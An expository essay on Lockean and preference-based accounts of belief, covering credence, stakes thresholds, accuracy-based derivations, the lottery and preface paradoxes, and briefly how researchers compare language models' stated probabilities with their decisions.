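# Lockean and Preference-Based Accounts of Belief, and Their Application to AI Systems

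## Confidence, preference and outright belief

Epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief, describes a person either as believing a proposition or not, or as being more or less confident of it. Two accounts of how these descriptions fit together define belief in terms of something else. On the Lockean account, to believe a proposition is to be confident of it above some threshold. On the preference account, which Weatherson set out in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (2005), to believe a proposition is to have preferences that would not change if one took it as given. Weatherson has since moved away from this view, and in *Knowledge* (2024) calls it a mistake to have computed beliefs from the outputs of deliberation when the inputs are what matter. Philosophers devised both accounts for humans, but researchers now ask a similar question about large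 language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt. Such a system can both report a probability and make a decision, and it is not obvious that the two are related.

Jackson's survey *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020) gives the example of a person who believes both that it will be sunny tomorrow and that 1 + 1 = 2. Jackson puts the person's confidence at about 0.9 for the first and about 0.9999 for the second. The person therefore believes that it will be sunny while allowing about a one in ten chance that it will not be. This raises the question of what belief consists in, if it leaves that much room for error.

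Outright belief might be a further state, over and above confidence. Jackson calls this view dualism, and some of its defenders hold that belief, unlike high confidence, lets a thinker of limited capacity ignore small possibilities of error and reason more simply. Weatherson objects that if the mind had one system for what is true and another for what is probable, the two should be able to vary independently, and it is hard to imagine them doing so. This objection is not decisive because, as Jackson points out, two distinct states might always vary together. Still, neither the Lockean nor the preference account includes a second state. On the Lockean account, how confident a person is of things fully determines what the person believes, while the preference account adds the person's aims and situation.

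### Credence

The technical word for a degree of confidence is credence. It is a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for full confidence that a proposition is true and 0 for full confidence that it is false. A proposition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, is a set of possibilities, namely those in which it is true; "it will be sunny tomorrow" covers all the ways tomorrow could go that include sunshine. A person's credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability:

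- No proposition has a credence below 0.
- A proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
- If p and q cannot both be true, the credence in "p or q" is the credence in p plus the credence in q.

It follows that the credences in p and not-p add up to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in sunshine has a credence of 0.1 in its absence. It also follows that if p entails q, the credence in p cannot be higher than the credence in q. Since "p and q" entails both p and q, nobody with coherent credences is more confident of a conjunction than of either of its parts.

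Coherence is a standard for credences, and real people often fall short of it. The traditional argument for the standard uses bets. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will be sunny and 0.6 that it will not, and pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each outcome. The tickets cost $1.20 together and pay back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The argument has some force even if nobody buys the tickets, because it is odd to regard both prices as fair.

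Credences can also be conditional. The credence in q given p is the share of p's credence that falls on possibilities where q is true as well:

Pr(q | p) = Pr(p and q) / Pr(p), provided that Pr(p) is above 0.

If someone has credence 0.9 that it will be sunny and 0.72 that it will be sunny and the beach crowded, their credence that the beach will be crowded given that it is sunny is 0.72/0.9, or 0.8. Two propositions p and q are independent when supposing p makes no difference to the credence in q, so that Pr(q | p) = Pr(q). The credence in both together is then the product of the two credences. For example, if the person also has credence 0.9 that a parcel will arrive on time, and this is independent of the weather, their credence that the day will be sunny and the parcel on time is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how the two propositions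 are correlated.

### Expected utility and the stakes threshold

Credence alone does not explain a choice; what the person wants comes into it as well. Decision theorists represent wants by utilities, numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome would be for the person. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the person's credences as weights:

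EU(A) = Pr(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + Pr(S₂) × U(A, S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the world might be in, and U(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A when the world is in state S₁. This simple form of the formula assumes that the act does not affect which state the world is in, just as a bet on the weather does not affect the weather. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

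Now take a single bet on p that gains g if p is true and loses l if p is false, where declining leaves everything as it is. Write c for the agent's credence in p. Accepting has an expected utility of cg − (1 − c)l, and declining has an expected utility of 0. Accepting is therefore better when cg is greater than (1 − c)l. Moving the terms in c to one side gives c(g + l) > l, and so

c > l/(g + l).

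This fraction is the stakes threshold of the bet. In an example from Weatherson, a bet on a well-supported historical claim gains $1 if the claim is true and loses $500 if it is false. If we treat dollars as utilities, the threshold is 500/501, or about 0.998. A person with credence 0.9 should decline, since accepting has an expected value of $0.90 − $50, a loss of $49.10. If the possible loss is only $5, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 0.83, and the same person with the same credence should accept. A stakes threshold is specific to an option and differs from the threshold in the Lockean account, which is the level of confidence required for belief.

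The formula also works in reverse. If an agent is exactly indifferent between taking and declining a bet, the agent's credence should equal the bet's stakes threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "fair betting ratio" as one traditional way to measure credence, but the method is fallible. A woman whose credence in sunshine is 0.55 may risk $5.50 to win $4.50 but refuse to risk $550 to win $450, though the ratio is the same, because she cannot afford the larger loss. If she dreads a certain party's victory, she may pay $20 for a bet that returns $100 if it wins, even if she thinks it very unlikely to win, as a kind of insurance against disappointment. Frank Ramsey, who laid much of the groundwork for this theory in the 1920s, dealt with the first problem by measuring the stakes in utility instead of money. But inferring a credence from a choice then requires knowing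 the utilities first, or inferring them at the same time.

Ramsey defined a degree of belief by its role in choice: it is the fraction by which a person multiplies the value of a good or bad outcome when deciding what to do. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, argues that this definition mistakes one effect of a credence for the whole. A man's growing confidence that there is a stranger in the house explains why he would bet on it, but it also explains his fear. Low confidence of getting a job explains a friend's sadness. If a credence were only a disposition to choose in a certain way, it would be a mystery why that disposition so regularly accompanies fear and sadness. Christensen adds that a being with no preferences could still represent some things as more likely than others. The argument seems right, though choices are still good evidence of credence.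 It also doesn't refute the preference account, which uses preferences to define outright belief, not credence.

### Preference on a supposition

The preference account also uses the notion of conditional preference. A person prefers A to B given p when the person ranks doing A in a world where p is true above doing B in a world where p is true. In terms of expected utility, this compares A and B using credences conditional on p instead of the person's ordinary credences. In the $500 bet, the person with credence 0.9 prefers to decline. Given that the historical claim is true, though, the person prefers to accept, because accepting then yields a dollar. With only $5 at risk, the person prefers to accept whether or not we suppose the claim is true.

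Weatherson distinguishes a preference given p from the preference a person would have after learning p. The two usually agree, except when the learning itself makes a difference. Chalmers and Hájek, in *Ramsey + Moore = God*, cite the sentence "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it." A woman may reasonably be confident of this if her partner is clever enough, but she could not learn that the partner is cheating and still think she will never know. Suppose she is choosing between dinner with the partner tonight and an evening at home, and wants only a pleasant evening. Given that the partner is cheating, she prefers the dinner, because in the case she is supposing she suspects nothing and enjoys herself. If she learned of the cheating, she would prefer to stay at home.

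Chalmers and Hájek show what goes wrong when someone treats supposing and learning as the same thing. They consider the rule that "if p, then q" is acceptable to a person exactly when, on coming to accept p and considering q, she would accept q. When q is "I believe p", a rational person who accepts p and considers q should accept q too, since it is absurd to accept "p, but I do not believe it". The rule therefore implies that she should accept "if p, then I believe p" for every p, and so conclude that she believes every truth. The problem disappears if the test is whether her credence in q given p is high, because her credence that she believes p, given p, can be arbitrarily low.

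### What belief is, and when it is rational

A theory of belief can be a claim about what belief is or about when belief is rational, and the same formula can often express either. Jackson distinguishes the two claims for credence thresholds. The first is that believing it will be sunny just is having a high enough credence that it will be, so nobody could have that credence without the belief. The second, which Jackson calls the Lockean thesis, is the norm that one ought to believe a proposition just when one has a rational high credence in it. Under this norm, a person can have a rational high credence without the belief, but is making a mistake. A dualist can accept the second claim and reject the first.

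Weatherson means the preference account as a claim about what an agent does believe, whether or not the agent should. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed a related norm in 2002, that a person is justified in believing p only if it is rational for the person to prefer as if p were true. They took this to show that practical interests bear on justification. Weatherson instead concludes that interests help determine whether a given credence amounts to belief, while the evidence alone determines which credence is justified. Two people with the same evidence could thus both be justified in a credence of 0.9, and that credence could amount to belief for one of them but not for the other, who has more to lose.

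The difference between a definition of belief and a norm for belief matters to anyone looking for beliefs in a new kind of agent. If an agent's confidence and its other behaviour do not fit a proposed definition, either it lacks the belief or the definition is wrong. If they do not fit a norm, the agent may have the belief but be irrational.

### Conjunction closure and consistency

Both accounts have to explain how beliefs combine. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. Conjunction closure is the principle that anyone who believes p and believes q also believes the conjunction of p and q. A set of beliefs is consistent when all of them are true in at least one possibility. Like the accounts themselves, closure and consistency can be claims about what believers are like or about what rationality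 requires of them.

People expect belief to satisfy them because someone who accepts each premise of an argument, and accepts that the premises entail the conclusion, seems to have no ground for objecting to the conclusion. Robert Stalnaker wrote in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Weatherson quotes, that such a person "could not intelligibly" object to it.

The two requirements are distinct. A person might believe that Ann is at home, that Ben is at home, and that they are not both at home. These beliefs are inconsistent because they cannot all be true, but any two of them can be, so none is self-contradictory. Under conjunction closure, the person must also believe that Ann and Ben are both at home and, combining this with the third belief, must believe a contradiction.

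### What a test needs

To find out whether an agent has credences at all, an investigator needs its choices, its stated confidences (the probabilities or grades of certainty it reports when asked), and a principle that connects them. Choices alone are not enough, because a refused bet shows at most that the credence was below the stakes threshold, and only if the investigator has the utilities right. Stated confidences alone are not enough either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a probability reported by a language model could be just more text, unconnected to any decision the model makes. They therefore ask for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so that neither answer can influence the other. Experimenters who study people cannot easily do this, since asking someone for a belief may change what the person does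 next.

Expected utility is the obvious principle for connecting confidence with preference, but it is demanding, and we can't simply assume that a model wants money. Yamin and colleagues use two weaker requirements. A model's choices must shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises, and the choices must carry no further information about the truth once the stated probability is known. Neither requirement assumes particular utilities.

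Another way is to put the stakes into the instructions, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In one of their tasks, the model decides whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. They can tell the model to order the test if the probability of disease is above 33 per cent, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at 2:1 odds. By the formula l/(g + l), with a loss of 1 and a gain of 2, all three set the same threshold of one third. An agent that follows the instructions and acts on a single credence will order the test or take the bet under every wording if its credence is 0.4, and under none if it is 0.2.

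## Belief as confidence above a threshold

Richard Foley, whose work in the early 1990s gave the Lockean account its modern form, made two claims about belief and confidence. The first is that when we say we believe something, we mean only that our confidence in it is high enough "for our attitude to be one of belief". The second is that it is rational to believe a proposition just in case it is rational to have that much confidence in it. Foley called the second claim the Lockean thesis. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva (2024) calls the first claim, about what belief is, the Threshold View, which is another name for the Lockean account.

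The Lockean thesis is named for Book IV of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), which deals with knowledge and probability. Locke held that assent comes in degrees, from full assurance down to doubt and distrust, and that a rational mind makes its assent as firm as the grounds of probability allow. He did not say what degree of assent is enough for belief, and Foley found only hints of the thesis in Locke's text.

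The Lockean account entails the Lockean thesis, because if belief and sufficient confidence are the same state, whatever makes the confidence rational also makes the belief rational. The thesis does not entail the account, since a dualist can accept the thesis too. Silva splits the thesis into two halves, which face different objections. The sufficiency half is that rational high confidence is enough for rational belief, and a lottery ticket is a possible counterexample. The necessity half is that belief is rational only with high confidence, and a sports pundit who names a likely champion seems to be a counterexample.

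### Where the threshold lies

According to Silva, there is little agreement about how much confidence is enough for belief, beyond the idea that the threshold is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The reason for the lower limit is that if a credence of 0.5 were enough, anyone about to toss a fair coin would believe both that it will land heads and that it will not.

Robert Stalnaker objected that any particular threshold is bound to seem arbitrary. Weatherson illustrates the objection with two credences, 0.9786 and 0.9875. Ordinarily the difference between them hardly matters. But if the threshold lies between them, a person with the higher credence believes the proposition and a person with the lower one does not, and the difference between believing and not believing is supposed to be important.

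Foley replied that talk of belief is vague, so we should not expect an exact threshold. Shaffer (2018) agrees that the difficulty of naming a level is not a direct objection to the claim that enough confidence suffices for belief. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, defends a vague threshold at more length. "Tall" has borderline cases and no sharp boundary, but we don't conclude that nobody is tall. Likewise, someone might clearly believe a proposition at a confidence of 0.97, clearly not believe it at 0.6, and be a borderline believer somewhere in between.

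Weatherson doubts that vagueness helps. On one theory of vagueness, a vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, so there is still a number at which belief begins. On another, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Every such way of making "belief" precise sets some number as the threshold, so the sentence "there is a number at which belief begins" is true, even though the number differs from one way to another. Weatherson thinks that only a theory on which truth comes in degrees would avoid this result, and that such theories have serious problems.

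On its own, this rejoinder seems to prove too much. The same reasoning yields a height at which people become tall, yet tallness is still a matter of height. The objection gets its force from the assumption that belief matters in a way that tallness does not. If we explain what people do by what they believe, we would like the line between believing and not believing to fall somewhere that makes a difference to what they do.

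Roger Clarke defends setting the threshold at 1, and points out that there is a qualitative difference between having some doubt and having none. But with the threshold at 1, people believe almost nothing. Keefe is more confident that London is in England than that Bern is in Switzerland, so she is less than certain about Bern, but she surely believes both.

Clarke avoids this problem by letting credences vary with context. A person's credence is then a measure over only the possibilities they take seriously at the time. In an ordinary conversation nobody takes seriously the possibility of an elaborate deception about Swiss geography, so the credence about Bern is 1. Keefe objects that someone whose credence that Strasbourg is in France is 1 should consider it fair to bet everything they own on it against £1. Clarke replies that offering the bet would change the context and lower the credence.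 But people don't consider the bet fair even when nobody has offered it. Keefe adds that an optimist and a pessimist may take the same unlikely possibility seriously and still differ in how confident they are. These objections are convincing, and they imply that the certainty version can describe very few beliefs.

Other versions keep the threshold below 1 but let it vary, for instance by rising when more is at stake. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst uses two examples to argue that it can also differ between propositions. Someone about to toss a coin three times will say they think it will land heads at least once, which has a probability of 0.875. The same person, on hearing that a new study gives a 0.9 chance that a fundamental particle exists, may well say that they don't think so yet and want more data. No single threshold fits both responses, because it would have to be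 below 0.875 and above 0.9.

Keefe suspects that even a vague, movable threshold on one scale is too simple. In an example she takes from Eric Schwitzgebel, a man forgets the surname of a college neighbour over thirty years. At some point it is unclear whether he still believes that the neighbour had that name, because he can recall it only on some occasions. Falling confidence does not seem a good description of what is happening to him.

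### Deriving the threshold from accuracy

If the threshold can move, we need some account of what sets it. One answer starts from the idea that it is good to believe truths and bad to believe falsehoods. Suppose a true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points, and not believing scores 0. For a person whose credence in p is c,

expected score of believing p = cR − (1 − c)W.

This has the form of the expected utility of a bet that gains R or loses W. Believing p therefore has a higher expected score than not believing it when c is above the stakes threshold of that bet:

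c > W/(R + W).

If R = 1 and W = 9, a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and the threshold is 9/10. At a credence of 0.95, believing has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than not believing. At 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so not believing is better. At exactly 0.9, the two options tie.

Believing p is in effect betting on p, with accuracy at stake. This partly answers Stalnaker. A threshold of 0.9786 is right for someone who regards a false belief as about 46 times as bad as a true one is good, while 0.9875 is right for someone who regards it as 79 times as bad. These attitudes to error are quite different, even though the two thresholds look almost the same. It is still hard to say why anyone's ratio should be 46 rather than 47, but it would not be surprising if people's aversion to error were imprecise.

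The formula also explains the lower limit of one half. If R were greater than W, a person could believe both p and not-p and be sure of a positive total, R − W. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, rules this out by stipulating that R is no greater than W, which keeps the threshold at 0.5 or above.

Easwaran starts with beliefs rather than credences. He assumes that there are finitely many ways things might be, and that a person simply believes or does not believe each proposition. He also assumes that R and W are the same for all propositions, and that the score of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores. One set dominates another if it scores at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case. Easwaran says that a rational person does not have a dominated set of beliefs.

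Suppose that exactly one of three suspects broke a window. A detective who believes of each suspect that this one is innocent has two true beliefs and one false belief, whoever did it, and scores 2R − W. A detective who believes none of these things scores 0. If W is less than 2R, the detective with the three beliefs does better in every case, even though the beliefs cannot all be true. If W is more than 2R, the detective with no such beliefs does better in every case. This comparison does not use the probability that each suspect is guilty. But if we give each suspect a 1/3 probability of guilt, each has a 2/3 probability of innocence, which is above the threshold W/(R + W) exactly when W is less than 2R.

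Easwaran proves a general version of this for any assignment of probabilities that gives every possible situation more than 0. If a person believes every proposition whose probability is above W/(R + W) and none whose probability is below it, no other set of beliefs dominates theirs. If some situations have a probability of 0, he shows only that no other set scores better in every situation. The proof is that a dominating set would have a higher expected score, which is impossible because the threshold rule picks the beliefs with the highest expected score.

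Easwaran treats the probabilities as only a way of summarising the pattern of someone's beliefs. Many probability functions may fit the same pattern, and he sees no need to ask which is the person's real one. He isn't convinced that people have precise credences even about a fair coin. In his view, a person believes that the chance of heads is one half and has no belief about whether the coin will land heads. He thinks philosophers have mistaken the belief about chance for a credence of 0.5.

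Dorst uses the same mathematics to reduce belief to credence. He assumes that a person has credences that obey the probability axioms and ought to have whichever set of beliefs has the greatest expected accuracy given those credences. Any set of beliefs is a candidate, including an inconsistent one. If each true belief adds a fixed amount to a set's accuracy and each false belief subtracts a fixed amount, a rational person believes every proposition in which their credence is above a single threshold and none in which it is below. At the threshold itself, either attitude is permissible. Several earlier philosophers, including Isaac Levi, also asked what to believe given one's epistemic values, but they required from the start that beliefs be closed under deduction. Dorst says that this requirement is the only reason they did not arrive at the Lockean thesis.

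He then relaxes the assumptions. If truth matters more on some questions than on others, each proposition has its own R and W and therefore its own threshold. He also drops the assumption that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members. He assumes instead that the order in which a person considers propositions makes no difference to what it is rational to believe, and from this he derives a threshold for each proposition. Someone who thinks that the value of a belief depends on what else one believes might reject the assumption about order, because it leads back to the disputed claim that thresholds do not depend on the person's other beliefs.

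This supports the Lockean thesis more directly than the Lockean account. The derivation holds a person's credence fixed and asks whether they would do better with or without the belief, which makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, have the credence without the belief. Dorst gets from the norm to the reduction by adding the premise that we should posit a kind of mental state only if it helps to explain what rational agents do. He imagines a philosopher, Billy, who announces that he has discovered "thredence", a state that people are in whenever their credence is between 0.3 and 0.4. Billy has discovered nothing, because we can work out facts about thredence from facts about credence. Dorst argues that belief is likewise not a separate state if we can work out a rational agent's beliefs from its credences and priorities.

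One reply is that real people are not ideally rational, and may need beliefs because they cannot keep track of precise credences. Dorst answers that beliefs would not explain how people fall short of ideal rationality. Someone who is indifferent between taking and refusing a bet often stays indifferent when the prize goes up by a dollar, which should not happen if their credence is precise. Imprecise credences explain this, but adding beliefs to precise credences does not. This shows that imprecise credences are useful, but not that they do everything people have wanted beliefs to do, such as letting someone set a question aside.

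On this derivation, the threshold reflects a preference, because it is the credence above which a person who cares about accuracy prefers believing p to not believing it. William James made a similar point in *The Will to Believe* (1896), where he treated seeking truth and avoiding error as separate aims and left the balance between them to each person's "passional nature". Suppose two people have the same evidence and a credence of 0.8 in the same proposition. One regards error as three times as bad as truth is good, and so has a threshold of 0.75. The other regards it as nine times as bad, and so has a threshold of 0.9. By their own standards, only the first should believe the proposition. Credence alone therefore does not settle what each of them should believe, unless we insist on the same ratio for everyone. This brings the Lockean account closer to the preference account, which counts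 the preference between believing and not believing among those that matter, although the preferences in the derivation are only about being right or wrong.

### A single lottery ticket

Lottie has one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999 and would bet accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. Her ticket wins. Williamson (2020) argues in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. She believed that the chance of losing was 0.9999, and it was. If she had believed that the ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken. So she did not believe it, despite her high credence.

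Raising the threshold does not help. Suppose a newspaper misprints one football score in a thousand. A reader of last night's score can reasonably believe it with a credence of about 0.999, which is lower than Lottie's. Any threshold low enough to count the reader as believing the score will also count Lottie as believing that her ticket will lose. The two seem to differ in the kind of evidence they have. Lottie's is merely statistical, and Silva describes a common view on which such evidence, short of certainty, never makes outright belief rational. Such evidence makes a proposition likely but, unlike perception, memory or a good explanation, gives no other reason to think it true.

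A Lockean can reply that Lottie was in error. Her credence of 0.9999 was reasonable, but because the claim was false, it was about as inaccurate as a credence can be. Dorst gives the analogy of a student who scores 98 in an exam and gets an A. The student has the best possible grade but not the best possible score, though both evaluate the same performance. Similarly, we could say that Lottie's state was faultless as a response to her evidence but wrong as a belief. Dorst also thinks that, outside philosophy, people form opinions on statistical evidence all the time. When they hear that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, they say they think it will rain, and when someone else holds a lottery ticket, they think it will lose.

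These remarks make it less odd to say that Lottie thinks her ticket will lose, but she does not use that proposition as a premise when she decides what to do. If the prize is $1 million, the ticket is worth about $100 to her on average, and she would be foolish to give it away for nothing because it will lose. For Williamson, outright belief in a proposition involves a disposition to use it as a premise in such decisions. Lottie relies instead on the proposition that her chance of losing is 0.9999, which has different consequences for action. Williamson gives the more everyday example of a juror who grows more confident of the defendant's guilt as the evidence comes in, but holds off believing it until the lawyers have finished.

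Dorst concedes that Lockean belief does not play this role, and assigns it to being sure, which he equates with having a credence of 1. Williamson has an example against this too. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability that it will land tails at least once is 1, and so is her credence, but she does not rule out that it will land heads every time. If she ruled out everything with a probability of 0, she would rule out every possible result, because each infinite sequence of heads and tails has that probability. The example is remote from anything that will happen, but it shows that ruling something out is not the same as giving it a credence of 0, and Dorst's proposal requires them to be the same.

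### The pundit's favourite

At the start of the season, a television host asks a football pundit which team she thinks will win the league, and she names one. When asked for odds, she gives that team a 30 per cent chance and each of its rivals less. She has sincerely said that she thinks the team will win, but her odds imply that it probably won't. If thinking something is the same as believing it, she believes the team will win even though her credence is well below one half.

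John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre used examples of this kind in 2016 to argue that belief, in the ordinary sense, is weak. Williamson sets out their evidence in some detail. It sounds fine to say that Mary believes it is raining but is not sure. It sounds contradictory to say that someone thinks Spurs will win but it's not that he believes they will, so "think" does not seem to name a weaker state than "believe". They also point to the effect of "not" on these verbs. "Mary does not think it will rain" normally conveys that she thinks it will stay dry, whereas "Mary is not sure it will rain" does not convey that she is sure it will stay dry. Weak verbs such as "want" typically follow the first pattern, and strong ones such as "need" do not. Their rough account is that a person believes something when, from that person's point of view, it is significantly more likely than the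 salient alternatives and its likelihood is above some level that the context sets.

Dorst shows how far a movable threshold can accommodate this. In one of his examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who will win, we say we think Steve will. If a single rival holds the other 520 tickets, we say we think the rival will win. And if someone asks whether Steve will win or lose the original lottery, we say he'll lose. Our credence that Steve will win is 0.48 in all three cases, and only the alternatives or the question change.

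Dorst's explanation is that a question changes how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose a true belief about who will win has a value of 1 and a false one has a value of −2. The threshold is then 2/3, and we have no belief about Steve either way. The question "Who do you think will win?" calls for a name and makes it less bad to name the wrong person. Once the value of a false belief has risen to −0.923, the threshold is just under 0.48, and we count as believing that Steve will win. If Steve had only 5 tickets and 995 people had one each, we would count as believing this only if a false belief were about 1/199 as bad as a true one is good. That is why people in this case say they have no idea, unless the questioner makes clear that any guess will do.

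The same treatment works for the pundit, whose threshold for "they will win" has to fall below 0.3. It avoids the absurd result that she believes both that her team will win and that it will not. Dorst requires the value of a true belief to be smaller than the disvalue of falsely believing its negation. So when the threshold for "they will win" drops below 0.3, the threshold for "they will not win" rises above 0.7, and her credence of 0.7 that they will not win is too low to meet it.

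A threshold that moves this freely may seem to explain nothing, since some assignment of thresholds would fit any set of beliefs. Dorst replies that the thresholds are constrained because the question under discussion sets the values that determine them. This reply is reasonable for the lottery examples, where we can vary the question and predict the change. It would be less reasonable if our only evidence that the values had changed was the belief we wanted to explain.

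Williamson accepts that "think" and "believe" are weak in the pundit's conversation, but not that they are weak everywhere. A question that begins with "who" or "which" forces a choice between the answers on offer, and other verbs also weaken when a question does this. A lawyer might ask which a client wants, to settle for $100,000 or to risk a trial. The client can truthfully say that they want to settle, but this doesn't show that wanting is always so lukewarm. When a preacher tells a congregation that they must believe that Jesus can save them, the preacher means more than that they should think it fairly likely. Williamson conjectures that, when nothing in the context forces a comparison, we count someone as believing a proposition if they treat it much as people treat the things they know. English also has the phrase "fully believe", and we can say that someone who merely thinks that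 Spurs will win does not fully believe it.

Another reason he gives for thinking that belief is not always weak concerns what belief is for. If a person's credence in rain goes from 0.51 to 0.49, then on a weak view they may have changed their mind about whether it will rain, even though they had to plan for both kinds of weather before and still do. Belief of this kind has little connection with action, so it is hard to see why people would talk about it so much. The pundit example shows that we sometimes use the word "think" for a credence below one half, but not that the pundit would act on what she thinks by, for example, betting her savings on the team.

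## Why beliefs above a threshold do not combine

The person in the earlier example has credence 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny, 0.9 that a parcel will arrive on time, and only 0.81 that both will happen. If the threshold for belief is 0.85, this person believes each proposition but not their conjunction. So conjunction closure fails on the Lockean account.

The failure doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let t be the threshold, and let p and q be independent propositions that each have credence c. The credence in "p and q" is c², so the person believes p and believes q, but not both together, whenever

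t < c ≤ √t.

Some credences always fall in this range, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. With a threshold of 0.9, the range is from 0.9 to about 0.949, and with a threshold of 0.99, it is from 0.99 to about 0.995. Raising the threshold makes the range narrower, but only a threshold of 1 gets rid of it.

When the propositions are not independent, we can still say how low the credence in a conjunction can go. Take n claims, each with credence c. Their conjunction is false only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of error, n(1 − c). Therefore

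Pr(all n claims are true) ≥ 1 − n(1 − c).

If the right-hand side is negative, the lower limit is 0. The conjunction's credence equals the lower limit when no two of the claims could be false together. At the other extreme, if the claims must be either all true or all false, the conjunction has the same credence c as each claim. For c = 0.99, the possibilities are as follows.

| Number of claims | Lowest possible credence in all of them | Credence if they are independent | Highest possible credence |
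|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the person believes the conjunction of any four of these claims, however the claims are related. The person does not believe the conjunction of six independent ones, because its credence is about 0.941.

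### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg used a lottery in 1961 to show that this is more than a small gap. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and that the threshold is 0.99. The argument goes like this:

1. The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket.
2. If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
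3. So it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. It is certain that one ticket will win, so it is rational to believe that too.
5. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose and that one will win.

But it is never rational to believe a contradiction. Few philosophers want to deny this, so most must give up either the Lockean thesis, which supports the opening step, or closure. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that raising the threshold doesn't prevent inconsistency, because we can always imagine a larger lottery. Any fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces an inconsistency, where t is the threshold. For a threshold of 0.9999, that means more than 10,000 tickets.

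Someone who thinks that Lottie should not believe her ticket will lose, because her evidence is merely statistical, can reject the opening step. This is harder to do with the paradox that David Makinson published in 1965. An author has written a book that makes 300 claims, and has researched each of them carefully. In the preface she thanks her colleagues and takes responsibility for the mistakes that remain. The argument has a similar form:

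1. The author rationally believes each claim in the book.
2. She also rationally believes that at least one of them is false, because she knows how often careful authors make mistakes.
3. By closure, it is rational for her to believe that all 300 claims are true.
4. By closure again, it is rational for her to believe that all 300 are true and at least one is false.

Suppose her credence in each claim is 0.99, the claims are independent, and the threshold is 0.95. Her credence that every claim is true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.951. Even without combining any beliefs, she therefore has 301 that are all above the threshold but cannot all be true. With 298 claims, her credence that at least one is false would be slightly below the threshold. The result also depends on the claims being independent. If they all came from one archive and were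 true or false together, her credence that at least one is false would be only 0.01.

### Believing less

We could keep both closure and consistency by saying that people in these situations should have fewer beliefs. For the lottery, John Pollock proposed a principle of collective defeat, under which we are not justified in believing any of several conflicting claims if our reasons for each are equally good. We should therefore not believe of any ticket that it will lose. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that the same principle would leave Makinson's author with no justified belief in anything her book says.

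Pollock therefore looked for a difference between the two cases. In the lottery, the tickets are negatively relevant to one another, because if one loses, each of the others becomes more likely to win. The claims in the book are not related in this way. Pollock concluded that the author may believe all of them and should give up the belief that one is false.

But some lotteries are like the preface in this respect. *Probabilistic Acceptance* cites work by Goodwin and Neufeld on state and provincial lotteries in which the tickets are independent. If there are a million possible combinations of numbers and five million people buy tickets with randomly chosen numbers, whether one ticket wins has no bearing on whether another does, and there may be several winners or none. The probability that somebody wins is about 0.993, although each ticket is almost certain to lose. So the paradox remains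 even though these tickets lack the negative relevance that might have been the reason for not believing that they will lose.

Another way to believe less is to consider the propositions one by one and accept each probable one unless it conflicts with those already accepted. In Kyburg's lottery, a person who does this accepts that the first ticket will lose, then the second, and so on, until only one ticket is left. Since some ticket must win, they have to conclude that the last one will. Someone who leaves a different ticket until last will be sure of a different winner. Each person's beliefs are consistent, but they include a confident prediction for which there is no evidence.

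### What a threshold does guarantee

A person with coherent credences can hold some inconsistent sets of beliefs but not others. Suppose the threshold is above 2/3 and such a person believes p and believes q. Their credence that p is false and their credence that q is false are each below 1/3. Their credence that at least one of the two is false is therefore below 2/3, which is too low for belief. So they may fail to believe the conjunction, but they cannot believe that it is false. For example, they cannot at once believe that Ann is at home, that Ben is at home, and that they are not both at home.

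More generally, if someone believes n propositions at a threshold of t, their credence that all n are true is above 1 − n(1 − t). When n is at most 1/(1 − t), this lower bound is at least 0, so all n can be true together. With a threshold of 0.95, any 20 beliefs must be consistent, and only larger sets can be inconsistent. The author's 301 beliefs are well over this limit.

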